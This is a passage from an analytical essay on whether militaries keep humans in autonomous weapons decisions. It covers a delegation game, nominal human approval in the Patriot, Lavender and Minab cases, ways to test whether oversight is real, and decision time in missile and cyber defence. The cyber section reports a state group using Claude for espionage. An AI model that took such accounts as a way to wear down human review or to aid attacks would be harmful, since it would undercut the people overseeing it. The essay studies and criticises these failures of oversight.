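Splitting the scores of the earlier two-state game into separate gains and costs shows when these pressures would end human-machine teaming. The figures are again illustrative. If both states keep their teams, each scores 0. Four quantities determine the other scores:

- g is the gain from outpacing a rival that keeps its team.
- l is the loss from being outpaced.
- r is the cost of errors by a state's own machines.
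- s is the added cost to each state of escalation when both delegate.

A state that delegates alone scores g − r, and its rival scores −l. If both delegate, each scores −r − s. A state therefore gains by delegating first if g is greater than r. Once its rival has delegated, it gains by following if r + s is less than l. In the table, g is 4, l is 6, and r and s vary.

| r | s | If the rival keeps its team | If the rival delegates | Result |
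|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | Delegate: 2 beats 0 | Delegate: −3 beats −6 | Both delegate and score −3 |
| 5 | 0.5 | Keep the team: 0 beats −1 | Delegate: −5.5 beats −6 | Two stable outcomes: both keep teams, or both delegate |
| 3 | 4 | Delegate: 1 beats 0 | Keep the team: −6 beats −7 | One delegates and scores 1; the other holds back and scores −6 |
| 7 | 1 | Keep the team: 0 beats −3 | Keep the team: −6 beats −8 | Both keep their teams and score 0 |

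When r is 2 and s is 1, the transitional argument works as its supporters describe, and both states end up worse off than if they had kept their teams. Better intentions would not prevent this unless the states could also bind each other to keep their teams.

When r is 5 and s is 0.5, the outcome depends on trust, as it did in the first version of the earlier game. A state should delegate only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to delegate. A false report that the rival had removed its operators could raise the state's estimate above that threshold.

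High escalation costs change the result. When r is 3 and s is 4, each state wants to be the only one to delegate, but neither wants to follow a rival that has already done so. The first state to commit gains, so both have a reason to hurry. If both commit at once, each scores −7, the worst score either can get in this case.

Teams last when r is 7 and s is 1, because machine errors do more harm than speed does good. Even a state that has fallen behind a delegating rival would make its position worse by delegating too. If the machines' decisions are bad enough, this answers Work's question.

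Better machines can end that stability. If s stays at 1 and r falls from 7, teaming remains the only stable outcome until r reaches 5. Between 5 and 4, teaming and full delegation are both stable. Below 4, both states delegate. Even if r fell to zero, each state would score −1 because of escalation, which is worse than the 0 it scored when its machines were unreliable.

In this game, fear of escalation is not enough to keep both states using teams. A high s stops both states from delegating together, but one state can still gain by delegating alone whenever g is greater than r. Both states would then need something outside the game to keep their teams, such as an enforceable agreement or a penalty for the state that delegates first.

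The states may also value errors differently, which was Kendall's worry. Suppose s is 1, and r is 2 for a state that cares little about civilian deaths but 7 for its more careful rival. The first state delegates and scores 2. The careful state keeps its team and scores −6, a heavy loss, but by its own values it would score −8 if it delegated too.

Evidence about real forces is relevant to all four quantities. How much time different kinds of combat allow affects g and l, and trials of machines with and without a person help to estimate r. Accidents and crises between automated forces provide evidence about s. What each state can learn about its rival's choices also matters, especially when both would prefer to keep their teams but neither wants to be the last to delegate.

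## The case that teams of people and machines stay stronger than machines alone

Some writers argue that a military force that keeps people in its decisions will beat one that removes them, so even a government with no moral qualms should want human-machine teams. They accept that speed matters, but think a slower force can gain more by avoiding machine errors than it loses through delay. This argument is separate from the moral objection to autonomous weapons. Many people think a person should answer for every killing, and that objection would stand even if human-machine teams lost wars.

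### Prediction and judgement

In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay distinguish two parts of making a decision, prediction and judgement. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a truck carries rockets, and judgement means deciding how much each possible outcome matters. They argue that AI makes prediction easier and so makes judgement and good data more valuable, much as cheaper bread raises the demand for butter.

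A simple calculation shows the difference. Suppose software estimates a probability p that a truck carries rockets. Let B be the benefit of destroying a rocket truck and C the harm of destroying a civilian one. Firing makes sense only if

p × B > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C ÷ (B + C).

If the harm equals the benefit, the force should fire whenever p is above 50%, but if the harm is 19 times the benefit, p must be above 95%. Better software makes p more accurate, but it does not determine C. If peace talks opened, C could rise overnight even though the trucks on the road would look the same.

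In an earlier essay, *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) write that machines first took over movement and firepower, then the collection and transmission of information, and are now starting to interpret it. Each change created more human work elsewhere. For example, guided weapons let smaller forces hit targets precisely, but commanding those forces became more complex.

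Goldfarb and Lindsay do not expect teams to be best at everything. They sort military tasks by how much data exists and how hard the judgement is:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear judgement** | Machines do better, as in logistics and administration | Automation is risky, as when a weapon picks the wrong target |
| **Difficult judgement** | Human-machine teams do better, as in intelligence and planning | People do better, as in strategy and command |

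Teams do best in only one of the scheme's four categories. Targeting can fall into another, risky automation, where the aim is clear but the data is poor. A state short of time might accept that risk, so the scheme makes a stronger case for lasting teams in headquarters than at a missile battery.

### Whether machines can take over judgement

Goldfarb and Lindsay concede that people can sometimes make a judgement once and let machines apply it many times. A commander who sets the threshold for trucks at 95% has already weighed the harm against the benefit. Software can then apply that threshold to thousands of trucks, and nobody needs to repeat the judgement unless circumstances change.

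Machines might also learn the judgement itself. *Prediction Machines*, Goldfarb's book with Ajay Agrawal and Joshua Gans, holds that only humans provide judgement, according to the extract published by O'Reilly. But officers leave a record of their decisions, and with enough of these records, software could predict what an officer would decide about the next truck. Better prediction would then not make human judgement more valuable, because software could substitute for it. General-purpose AI models can also now discuss trade-offs that nobody spelled out for them, which most machine learning in 2020 could not do.

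Imitating past decisions works best when there are many of them and the new case resembles them. It is least suited to decisions about what is worth killing and dying for and how much risk of war to accept, which Lindsay (2024), in *The More Dismal Science*, puts at the top of national strategy. Software could not learn from thousands of past decisions about trucks whether a government should give up a province to end a war. It could recommend an answer, but the government would still have to make the choice.

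This reply supports a role for human judgement mainly in the decisions furthest from the fighting. A cabinet can take several days to settle its war aims even if no person oversees each gun.

Relying on human judgement also has military disadvantages. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect AI to spread judgement among more people, including junior soldiers, and each extra person may be able to block or delay a decision. They also expect enemies to attack that judgement by spreading disinformation or dividing allies. They forecast longer and less decisive wars in which people matter more, but they don't go so far as to predict that the side with the best teams will win.

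### An enemy who changes the problem

When a machine has learned to solve one problem, the enemy has a reason to set it a different one. In a well-known demonstration included in JCN 1/18, an image classifier labelled a photograph as a panda with 57.7% confidence, then as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence after researchers changed the pixels in a way no person would notice. In other experiments, stickers on road signs caused self-driving cars to misread the signs. Kaushal and colleagues expect that, even as AI improves, it will remain open to deceptions that would not fool a human operator.

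The problem is older than machine learning. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay, 2023) revisits the Strategic Defense Initiative, the 1980s American plan for an automated shield against nuclear missiles. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from one of its advisory panels because he thought nobody could write software reliable enough for it. Programmers would have to make assumptions about the enemy's missiles and decoys, some of which the enemy could change on the day of battle. Better methods for proving software correct do not remove this difficulty, because a proof establishes only that a program meets its specification, and the specification may describe weapons the enemy no longer uses.

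Parnas observed that military software became reliable because people repaired it in the field. Helicopters carried programmers out to Navy ships, and trucks that housed computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. A force without people to make such repairs would keep repeating its mistakes.

Some invented figures show how much a team can gain by adapting. A machine force fires one missile a minute, and a team fires one every two minutes. Both hit with 80% of their shots. After an hour, the enemy introduces a decoy that cuts both hit rates to 20%. The team works out how to counter it in 30 minutes and returns to 80%, but the machine force stays at 20%. The team catches up 2 hours and 45 minutes after the decoy appears, when both forces have 81 hits. By then the machine force has fired 225 missiles, twice as many as the team.

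The human-machine team benefits from adapting only if the fight lasts long enough. If the battle ends sooner, the machine force wins. The missile shield was an extreme case, because Parnas expected that the war it was designed for would last only 30 to 90 minutes, which left no time for repairs.

If the machine force adds one officer who approves no shots but corrects the software 30 minutes after the decoy appears, it has 162 hits when the other two forces draw level, twice as many as either. An enemy's ability to adapt is therefore a good reason to keep people who can notice and fix a broken assumption, but not to make them approve each shot. A second program could also notice the falling hit rate, though it would have to work out what the enemy had done as well.

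The UK Ministry of Defence notes that when an enemy surprises people, shock can paralyse their decision-making. It adds that an automated system does not suffer from shock but cannot take the initiative.

Ray Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, argues from experience that people are essential in close combat. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a firefight in August 2009 in which radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy position. Ramos authorised his men to fire, and they hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers.

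Ramos thinks AI that flagged contradictions between the reports might have changed the outcome, but letting it make the decision would be a mistake. A child crouching by a road might be playing, hurt or planting a bomb, and he believes more data and computing power will not teach a machine to judge which. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less to confuse them. His story is stronger evidence for adding a machine to a human decision than for adding a person to a machine's decision, since the mistake he describes was a human one.

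### Speed and tempo

Speed is how quickly a force completes an action, while tempo is the pace of its useful activity compared with its opponent's. A battery that fires every ten seconds at empty vehicles is fast but has little tempo.

Boyd's full diagram of the OODA loop gives most of its detail to orientation, although the loop is often quoted in favour of speed. Arrows run from orientation straight to observation and to action, so a commander who understands the situation can act without a separate decision. If he misunderstands it, he will look in the wrong places and act on what he finds there. The UK Ministry of Defence quotes Boyd's order of priorities as "People, ideas, and hardware".

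A fast but wrong decision can help the opponent. Kaushal and colleagues report that Russia used cheap Shahed-136 drones to exhaust Ukraine's stocks of anti-aircraft missiles. An automated battery that fired at every drone within seconds would help this strategy succeed. A commander could counter it by letting some drones through and saving missiles for bombers. Software could follow the same policy, but only if someone had foreseen the need for it or the software could infer that need.

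*Modern War Journal* (2026), published by the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy, says in its introduction to an issue on AI and command that "speed absent judgment creates strategic risk."

Some of this year's argument about speed concerns how fast armed forces adopt AI, not how fast they fight. The Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* quotes Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, urging the military to "accelerate like hell" in adopting AI. Scharre (2026) supports the Pentagon's focus on speed but wants the testing of its AI to catch up. Andy Owen, a former British intelligence officer, wants technological progress itself to slow down. His argument in *The velocity of war and why faster isn't always smarter* is that the race is not worth the risk, which is not a prediction about who would win it.

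The distinction between speed and tempo, like Boyd's emphasis on orientation, helps the case for teams only while people still understand something about the battle that the machines miss. The British Army wants human-machine teams partly "to generate mass and tempo", and armies have long gained tempo by letting subordinates act without asking permission. If a machine understood the situation as well as a person does, letting it act alone would raise tempo further.

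### An advantage that rivals may find hard to copy

Kaushal and colleagues argue that teaming suits Britain and the United States better than it suits their rivals. They doubt that either country can count on better technology than China, so they look for an advantage in how people use it. Both countries trust junior ranks to adapt and innovate, and have long experience of combining different kinds of forces. Corruption, censorship and promotion for loyalty make these habits hard for authoritarian states to imitate, even if they have the same machines. The UK Ministry of Defence similarly wants to give command authority to the people closest to an operation, because it expects them to decide faster and better.

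Kaushal and colleagues expect China's army to use AI in the opposite way, to help senior commanders control their formations more tightly. They leave open which approach is more promising. They note that algorithms gave individual traders more control but made financial markets as a whole harder to predict, and an army of independent teams could have the same problem.

The argument rests mainly on three expert workshops held in 2022 and 2023 and on existing research, so it gives reasons why teams might favour the West but no measure of how much. It also implies that a British advantage in teaming could push some rivals towards full delegation to machines, because a rival whose junior officers are poorly trained or afraid to show initiative loses less by removing them.

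### Setting limits instead of approving shots

The person in a team need not slow it down if he or she sets the rules before the fight and changes them as it develops. Chess players call a person who plays with a computer's help a centaur, and Paul Scharre has applied the word to warfare. He argues that a force can combine the speed and precision of automation with human flexibility instead of choosing between people and machines. He distinguishes three human roles: operating the system, stepping in when it fails, and acting as its moral agent. Only the first two directly affect who wins. He accepts that the combination works less well when a task demands reactions faster than a person's.

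JCN 1/18 reaches a similar position through mission command, the modern name for the kind of freedom the Prussian army gave its commanders. Subordinates get enough freedom to act quickly, but not so much that they work against each other or take reckless risks. The UK Ministry of Defence expects commanders to strike the same balance with machines by varying how much autonomy the machines have. This also saves human attention, which is scarcer than the earlier drone trials alone suggest. A person can hold about seven items in working memory, but only two or three if the items keep changing.

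Crews on American destroyers and cruisers already work in teams with Aegis, an automated air defence system. Kaushal and colleagues note that its operators set its parameters, compare its data with the commander's judgement and decide how much autonomy to allow it. An officer on a ship guarding a port, for example, might let its weapons fire automatically for six hours at fast objects within ten kilometres. If a friendly jet had to land, she could change what the weapons do, without having to approve each shot, by suspending automatic fire along the jet's approach.

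### Whether this is still teaming

Setting limits in advance is a form of delegation, as was Robert Work's proposal that a person might choose only the type of target. Anyone who defends teams on these grounds accepts that a person will not approve each attack.

The arrangement can still make teams more stable, because it reduces what a rival gains by removing people altogether. In the first row of the earlier delegation game, the gain from outpacing a team (g) was 4, the loss from being outpaced (l) was 6, the harm from machine errors (r) was 2 and the harm from escalation (s) was 1, so both states delegated. Suppose teams now let machines fire within limits and are nearly as fast as machines alone. Let g fall to 1, l to 2 and r to, say, 1.5, since r now includes only the errors that a person would have prevented by changing the limits. A state that removes its people first scores −0.5,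 compared with 0 for keeping them. If its rival has already removed its people, the state scores −2 by keeping its team and −2.5 by following. Both states therefore keep their teams, but only while people's adjustments prevent more harm than the lost speed causes, and better machines could reverse that.

The adjustments also have to come in time. Kaushal and colleagues describe full autonomy as a system making decisions with no human intervention beyond its design and launch. A weapon whose limits nobody can change once the fight begins fits that description, however carefully people chose the limits. The person remains part of a working team during the fight only if

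time to notice a problem + time to change the limits < time left for the change to matter.

Suppose the officer on the ship needs five minutes to see that the limits are wrong and correct them. If missiles arrive in waves 20 minutes apart, she can use what she learns from the first wave to correct the limits before the second. She cannot affect a single 40-second attack once it starts. Setting limits therefore keeps people involved in a long battle, where they can still shape the outcome, but the 40-second attack counts as teaming only if the term is redefined to include a machine acting alone on earlier orders.

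Whether officers can make such changes also depends on what their governments buy. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) warns that as autonomous weapons spread and purchasing commitments deepen, it becomes harder to ensure that people can keep pace. Teams may also speed up their own replacement. Kaushal and colleagues acknowledge that teaming can lead to greater autonomy, because it lets militaries test the machines and learn to use them. When an officer corrects a limit, she also shows engineers a correction that the next version could make without her.

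## The case that people remain in the team but lose real control

Some writers expect competition to leave people at their posts but take away their influence. An officer still approves each strike or watches the console, so the human-machine team formally survives, but she lacks the time, information or standing to change the outcome. Such nominal control could spread without any government choosing to remove people from its decisions. The UK Ministry of Defence warned in JCN 1/18 about software that filters an operator's options, calling the result "the illusion of a human made decision".

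### How approval becomes a formality

The process starts when software sifts drone video, satellite images and intercepted messages and proposes targets much faster than analysts could find them. If it produces 180 recommendations an hour and one officer reviews them all without a break, she has 20 seconds for each. The last column of the table assumes that a careful check takes five minutes.

| Recommendations per hour | Time for each, with one reviewer | Reviewers needed for careful checks |
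|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 minutes | 1 |
| 60 | 1 minute | 5 |
| 180 | 20 seconds | 15 |
| 1,000 | 3.6 seconds | 84 |

In 20 seconds the officer can read a summary and glance at a picture, but she cannot request a newer photograph or call the unit that made the sighting. Suppose one recommendation in ten is wrong, so she ought to reject 18 of the 180. If she checks carefully, she gets through 12 in the hour and finds one or two of the errors, while the other 168 recommendations wait. If her commander will not accept a backlog, she has to approve most of them without checking them carefully.

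Trust can then become a habit. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's advice over contrary evidence, or to miss a problem because the computer did not flag it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in *Does Automation Bias Decision-making?* (1999) by giving 80 students a simulated flight task. Half the students had a computer aid that was usually right. They missed 41% of the events it failed to flag, while students without the aid missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed its wrong advice about 65% of the time, although other instruments contradicted it. The students had no flying careers or lives at stake, so the percentages may not apply to a military crew.

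Operators also lose practice. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), a US Army psychologist with more than 35 years of experience with the Patriot air defence system, writes that people who only monitor a machine are slower to notice when something is wrong and to take back control. Over the years they can lose basic skills, as pilots do when they rely too heavily on automatic flight controls. An officer who has approved thousands of recommendations and investigated very few has little basis for rejecting the next one. By then her approval is a formality, and her superiors can increase the number of recommendations again without any visible loss.

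This nominal control could last even though it makes little military sense. The officer delays every attack by 20 seconds and stops few mistakes, so a government that cared only about winning would either remove her or give her time to do the job. But her presence satisfies rules that require a human decision, and it provides someone to blame. After the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with an oil tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors, the US Navy initially blamed the crew. Later investigations pointed to problems with the ship's navigation software, according to *Machine Failing* (2024).

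### Patriot and other air defence systems

Air defence has the longest record, because some of its weapons have been able to fire automatically since around 1980. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, catalogued 28 such systems. Several of the guns and missiles can fire about six seconds after detecting a target, and Bode and Watts argue that the weapons' speed and complexity often leave operators unable to deliberate. They also argue that decades of small upgrades have left operators with less and less to decide. The armed forces of at least 89 countries use air defence systems, and Bode and Watts fear that this routine use is setting a low standard for human control while diplomats are still debating what the standard should be.

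The Patriot air defense system can run in semi-automatic mode, in which the operator must approve each launch, or in automatic mode, in which it fires unless the operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. These were two of Patriot's 11 engagements in the war.

The system had classified the Tornado as a missile homing in on the battery's radar, and the crew fired in self-defence, as the rules allowed. Commanders then kept their launchers on standby so that someone could check again before firing. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the officer had in effect authorised a shot without knowing it. The first available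 launcher fired, and its missile hit the F-18.

In a 1992 paper, Hawley had warned the Army about relying on automatic mode. But after Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, the Army reduced its crews' training and experience. He writes that officials thought little more than "a warm body" at the console satisfied the legal requirement for "positive human control". He regards an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew as fully automated in practice.

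A person can decide to fire and still lack real control. In January 2020 an Iranian crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, killing all 176 people aboard. Bode and Watts think the crew's Tor-M1 missile system was probably in manual mode. The operator had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data, without a full picture of the air traffic. He tried to get authorisation from his superiors but could not reach them.

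Bode and Watts chose cases that ended in disaster, so they can show how control fails but not how often. Patriot's 11 engagements are too few to give a reliable error rate. Still, the cases undermine the assumption that a weapon is under control because someone at the console has the authority to stop it.

### Machines that direct people

In *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, Sparrow and Henschke (2023) go further and expect machines to direct people. Scharre's centaur has a human head on a horse's body, so the person leads. A minotaur has a bull's head on a man's body, so in a minotaur team software chooses the targets and sets the goals, and people do the physical work.

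Their reason is that AI has advanced faster than robotics. Software can combine data from drones, satellites and helmet cameras to rank targets, but robots struggle to carry shells through mud or clear a building. The commander's decisions are therefore easier to automate than the soldier's labour. Amazon's warehouses already work this way. Software places goods wherever they will be quickest to collect and directs workers to them, and the workers could not find the products without it.

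An infantry squad might become a minotaur without anyone ordering it to. Suppose a soldier's headset marks a figure in a window as a threat. The software draws on more information than he has and is usually right, so ignoring it may endanger his comrades. Sparrow and Henschke expect such advice to become, in effect, an order. They also suspect that Phalanx and C-RAM, a similar gun that protects bases on land, are already minotaurs, because operators seldom overrule the systems. Scharre classes C-RAM as a centaur because an operator must authorise each engagement. Figures on how often operators refuse would help settle the disagreement, but Sparrow and Henschke give none.

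Sparrow and Henschke see a strong moral case for minotaurs, which might prevent friendly fire, save soldiers' lives and help a just side win. But letting a machine send people to their deaths may mean treating them as mere tools and subjecting them to arbitrary power. Sparrow and Henschke reply that human commanders already do much the same to their soldiers, but they still find it hard to shake the sense that giving a machine this authority would be wrong.

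Sparrow and Henschke's prediction that minotaurs will defeat centaurs relies largely on civilian examples and on the argument from speed. Unlike products in a warehouse, an enemy can hide and set traps, which could make machine direction work much less well. Better robots would also weaken the case for keeping people as labourers. And as Sparrow and Henschke acknowledge, a squad that follows software may still answer to a human officer, in which case people keep control one level up.

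### Human review in Gaza and Iran

The best-known allegation of nominal control concerns Lavender, the Israeli system mentioned earlier. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, who had interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers, reported in +972 Magazine that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target and adding nothing except a stamp of approval. The main check was whether the target was a man, although the officers knew that the system was wrong in roughly 10% of cases.

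The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. Abraham's sources were anonymous, and outsiders have no records that would show which account is right. The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because an army can require independent checks that its officers skip when they are short of time.

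Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign in the 2026 war with Iran, gave a similar assurance. He confirmed that his forces used AI to sift data and said, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). Hudson, writing for Foreign Policy in Focus, reports that American forces carried out 13,500 strikes and that Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, supported almost all of them.

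American forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, according to CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* That pace does not prove that human review was only a formality. Four reviewers on duty at all times could have given each target five minutes. Giving each target two hours would have required 84 reviewers on duty, and a large headquarters might have that many. Staff may also have examined many of the targets before the war.

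One of the first day's strikes hit a girls' school in Minab. It killed at least 157 people, 120 of them schoolchildren, according to Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026); other counts exceed 170. The school had once been part of a military base. A preliminary US Central Command assessment found that American maps did not show the school's conversion to civilian use, and that it had ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports this finding but describes AI's role in the strike as unclear. Officials told the New York Times that human error was a more likely cause than new technology.

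Those explanations are compatible, because a reviewer who approves a target without checking it has made a human error. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* notes that the school had a website and appeared on Google Maps, so the information was not hard to find. But a reviewer who relied on the old maps could have made the same mistake without AI. The Pentagon has not released a final public conclusion, and the public record does not show how long anyone spent on the target.

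At a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval might not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). They were warning about the quality of human approval, whereas Cooper had given an assurance only that approval takes place.

### What it costs to restore control

Defenders of human-machine teams can reply that people lose real control because of bad management, which armed forces can fix. Hawley points to air traffic control centres, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier decks, where crews stay alert to errors in complex and unpredictable conditions. He wants Patriot operators to practise on hard cases and learn when to distrust the system. The UK Ministry of Defence likewise calls for realistic training against thinking opponents, so that operators learn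 a system's critical limitations.

Training helps less if operators change jobs often. After 2003 the Army taught Patriot crews to question the system's classifications, but it did not lengthen their training much, and its personnel rules still reassigned them before they became expert. Similar mistakes recurred in tests whenever events departed from the script. Hawley doubts that anyone can reliably supervise such a system for long periods when almost nothing happens.

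A little knowledge of AI may even make people more likely to rely on it too much. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, 2024) describes an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with advice from a person or an AI. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it, while those who knew slightly more were the most likely to rely on it too much. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI training. Doctors who received correct AI advice averaged about 85% on diagnostic cases, but those given wrong advice on half the cases averaged 73%. The trial had no group working without AI, so it does not show whether the doctors would have done better alone.

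Better displays can give operators their own evidence. A recent version of the French Crotale air defence system adds an infrared camera, which lets the operator see whether a dot on the radar is an aircraft or a toy drone. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a bill that would, for five years, require American commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, except in missile defence. This would help only if the other source were sound, because an outdated map like those in the Minab case could meet the requirement and confirm the mistake.

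All these checks take time, and adding reviewers clears the backlog without shortening each check. In the earlier example, 15 reviewers could handle 180 recommendations an hour, but each target would still wait five minutes. That delay would have mattered little at Minab, where the target was a building, but a gun that moves every two minutes would be gone before the check was finished.

Patriot shows how much tighter human control can weaken a defence. After the F-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get permission, and Hawley writes that the rule in effect "took Patriot out of the fight". No more ballistic missiles came during the invasion, so the restriction did no harm. He still favours near-autonomous operation against large missile attacks, where operators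 who intervened too much would be overwhelmed.

An article in War on the Rocks argues that a person in the loop can make some systems perform worse. A person would struggle, for example, to interpret a group of hundreds of drones that share information and change their behaviour as they fly. For such weapons, it treats human control as an illusion that distracts from other ways to make AI safer.

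### Telling real control from nominal control

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require that a person approve each target with "enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment". Bode and Watts set three conditions that an inspector could check. Operators must understand how the system selects targets and where it tends to fail, know enough about the situation around them, and be able to question the machine's choice. They must also be able to abort the attack.

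The time spent on each decision is a useful measure, but 20 seconds might be enough to judge a tank in an empty desert. A better sign of real control is that officers take longer over ambiguous cases. If they spend the same 20 seconds on a tank and on a truck outside a hospital, they are probably not judging either target.

An inspector also has to compare the rejection rate with the software's error rate, because officers may rarely reject recommendations from software that is rarely wrong. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published in 2024 put Maven's accuracy in identifying objects at about 60%. At 60% accuracy, 40 of 100 identifications would be wrong, so a unit that accepted 95 of them would accept at least 35 errors. Newer software may be far more accurate, in which case the inspector would need a different benchmark.

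Even a rejection rate that matches the error rate can mislead. Suppose two officers each review 180 recommendations, of which 18 are wrong, and each rejects 18. One rejects exactly the wrong ones. The other picks 18 at random and catches, on average, fewer than two. What matters is

share of wrong recommendations rejected − share of correct recommendations rejected.

The careful officer scores 1, the random one averages 0, and one who approves everything also scores 0. An inspector could measure this by planting false recommendations among real ones during an exercise and counting how many the officers caught. The exercise would have to reproduce a wartime workload, since an officer who catches every error at 12 cases an hour may miss most of them at 180.

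Outsiders who cannot run such a test can still calculate the maximum average review time per target from the number of reviewers and strikes. If ten reviewers were on duty around the clock and the force struck 1,000 targets in a day, they could have spent an average of at most 14.4 minutes on each. But armed forces seldom publish staffing figures, and some basic records may not exist. When asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the US Department of War said it could not determine whether AI had been used, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI warfare is outpacing our ability to control it*.

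## Where in combat a human decision is too slow

Whether a person is too slow depends on how much time the fighting allows and on whether the person or something else takes up that time. A five-minute check, for example, fits easily into an attack on a building but not into the defence of a ship. Advocates of full delegation, however, tend to treat speed as decisive everywhere.

### Missile defence

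A ship's radar cannot detect a sea-skimming missile until the missile comes over the horizon. For a radar 20 metres above the water and a missile at 5 metres, the horizon is about 28 kilometres away. If the radar detects the missile at 25 kilometres, the ship has 83 seconds before impact if the missile travels at 300 metres a second, and 25 seconds if it travels at 1,000.

Part of that time goes to the defender's own weapon, which has to fly out to meet the missile. The National Academies' *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001) gives figures for Sea Sparrow, a missile that ships fire at incoming missiles. It works best when it meets its target between 1.5 and 6.5 kilometres away, after 6 to 25 seconds of flight. The crew must therefore launch by

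(detection distance − interception distance) ÷ missile speed − interceptor's flight time.

The last column of the table assumes that the radar and computer need 10 seconds to track and classify the missile.

| Missile speed | Interception distance | Latest launch after detection | Time left for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s | 6.5 km | 37 seconds | 27 seconds |
| 300 m/s | 1.5 km | 72 seconds | 62 seconds |
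| 1,000 m/s | 6.5 km | Already too late | None |
| 1,000 m/s | 1.5 km | 17.5 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

Against one slow missile, an officer can take 27 seconds to approve the first shot. If that shot misses, the crew has about 11 seconds to notice and fire again. Against a fast missile, the ship gets only one shot, at close range. An officer who takes 5 seconds to approve it uses a fifth of the missile's 25-second flight. If two fast missiles arrived together, she would have too little time to approve each shot separately.

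Intercepting the fast missile at a distance fails even if a machine decides instantly, because the interceptor is too slow. Better sensors could help more than faster decisions. A radar on an aircraft at 3,000 metres could in principle detect the same missile about 235 kilometres away, nearly four minutes before impact. With that much warning, an officer could approve the shot before the missile crossed the ship's horizon.

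Navies have long prepared for attacks that leave too little time for a human decision. The US Navy developed Aegis to counter large raids by Soviet anti-ship missiles, a rear admiral recalled in *Maritime Security Dialogue*, an event at the Washington think tank CSIS. Sea Sparrow's fire control runs automatically, and operators are there only to intervene. Another American ship defence system can recommend when to fire or, in automatic mode, fire weapons and launch decoys by itself, according to the training text *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*. Kunstmann (2025), writing for the US Navy in *Close-in Weapons Systems*, explains that close-in guns and missiles are a last line of defence, built to respond faster than people can.

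Crews switch such modes on when they expect an attack and can check which friendly aircraft are nearby, so they make the difficult judgement before the attack begins. The machine's task is narrow because few harmless objects fly at a warship at several hundred metres a second. A mistaken shot often wastes only ammunition, but it can also kill people, as Patriot missiles did in 2003.

American policy allows this use. An earlier version of the U.S. Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons let supervised systems choose targets other than people when defending crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. DefenseScoop (2023) reported that the 2023 version exempts such defences from senior-level review and also covers the defence of drones and robotic vehicles, so the exception no longer requires a crew to protect.

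### Cyber defence

An intruder who gets into one computer usually tries to move on to others. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) calls the time this takes "breakout time" and put the average for criminal groups in 2025 at 29 minutes. The fastest took 27 seconds. *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (Salivio, 2026) describes another intrusion in which data theft began within four minutes. Attackers who used AI increased their operations by 89% in a year. These are a vendor's figures about criminals, so they are only a rough guide to what a military defender would face.

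Suppose an analyst needs ten minutes to investigate an alert and disconnect the infected computer. That is about a third of the average breakout time, so the analyst can stop an average intruder if the alert comes early. Against an intruder who breaks out in 27 seconds, even an analyst who needed only one minute would be too late. Software then has to disconnect the computer, under rules that people set beforehand.

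Such rules are easier to accept in cyber defence than in missile defence because people can undo most mistakes. If an office laptop is wrongly disconnected, somebody loses an hour's work. Disconnecting an air defence radar during a raid could get people killed, so a commander might require approval to disconnect the radar but not the laptop. The U.S. Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons does not apply to cyber capabilities.

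Attackers are under less time pressure than defenders because they choose when to act. In November 2025 Anthropic, an American AI company, reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model Claude to spy on about 30 organisations. The AI did 80 to 90% of the work, at times making several requests a second. People still chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each campaign. Those pauses did the attackers little harm, but a defender who paused as often might lose the network.

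### Close air combat

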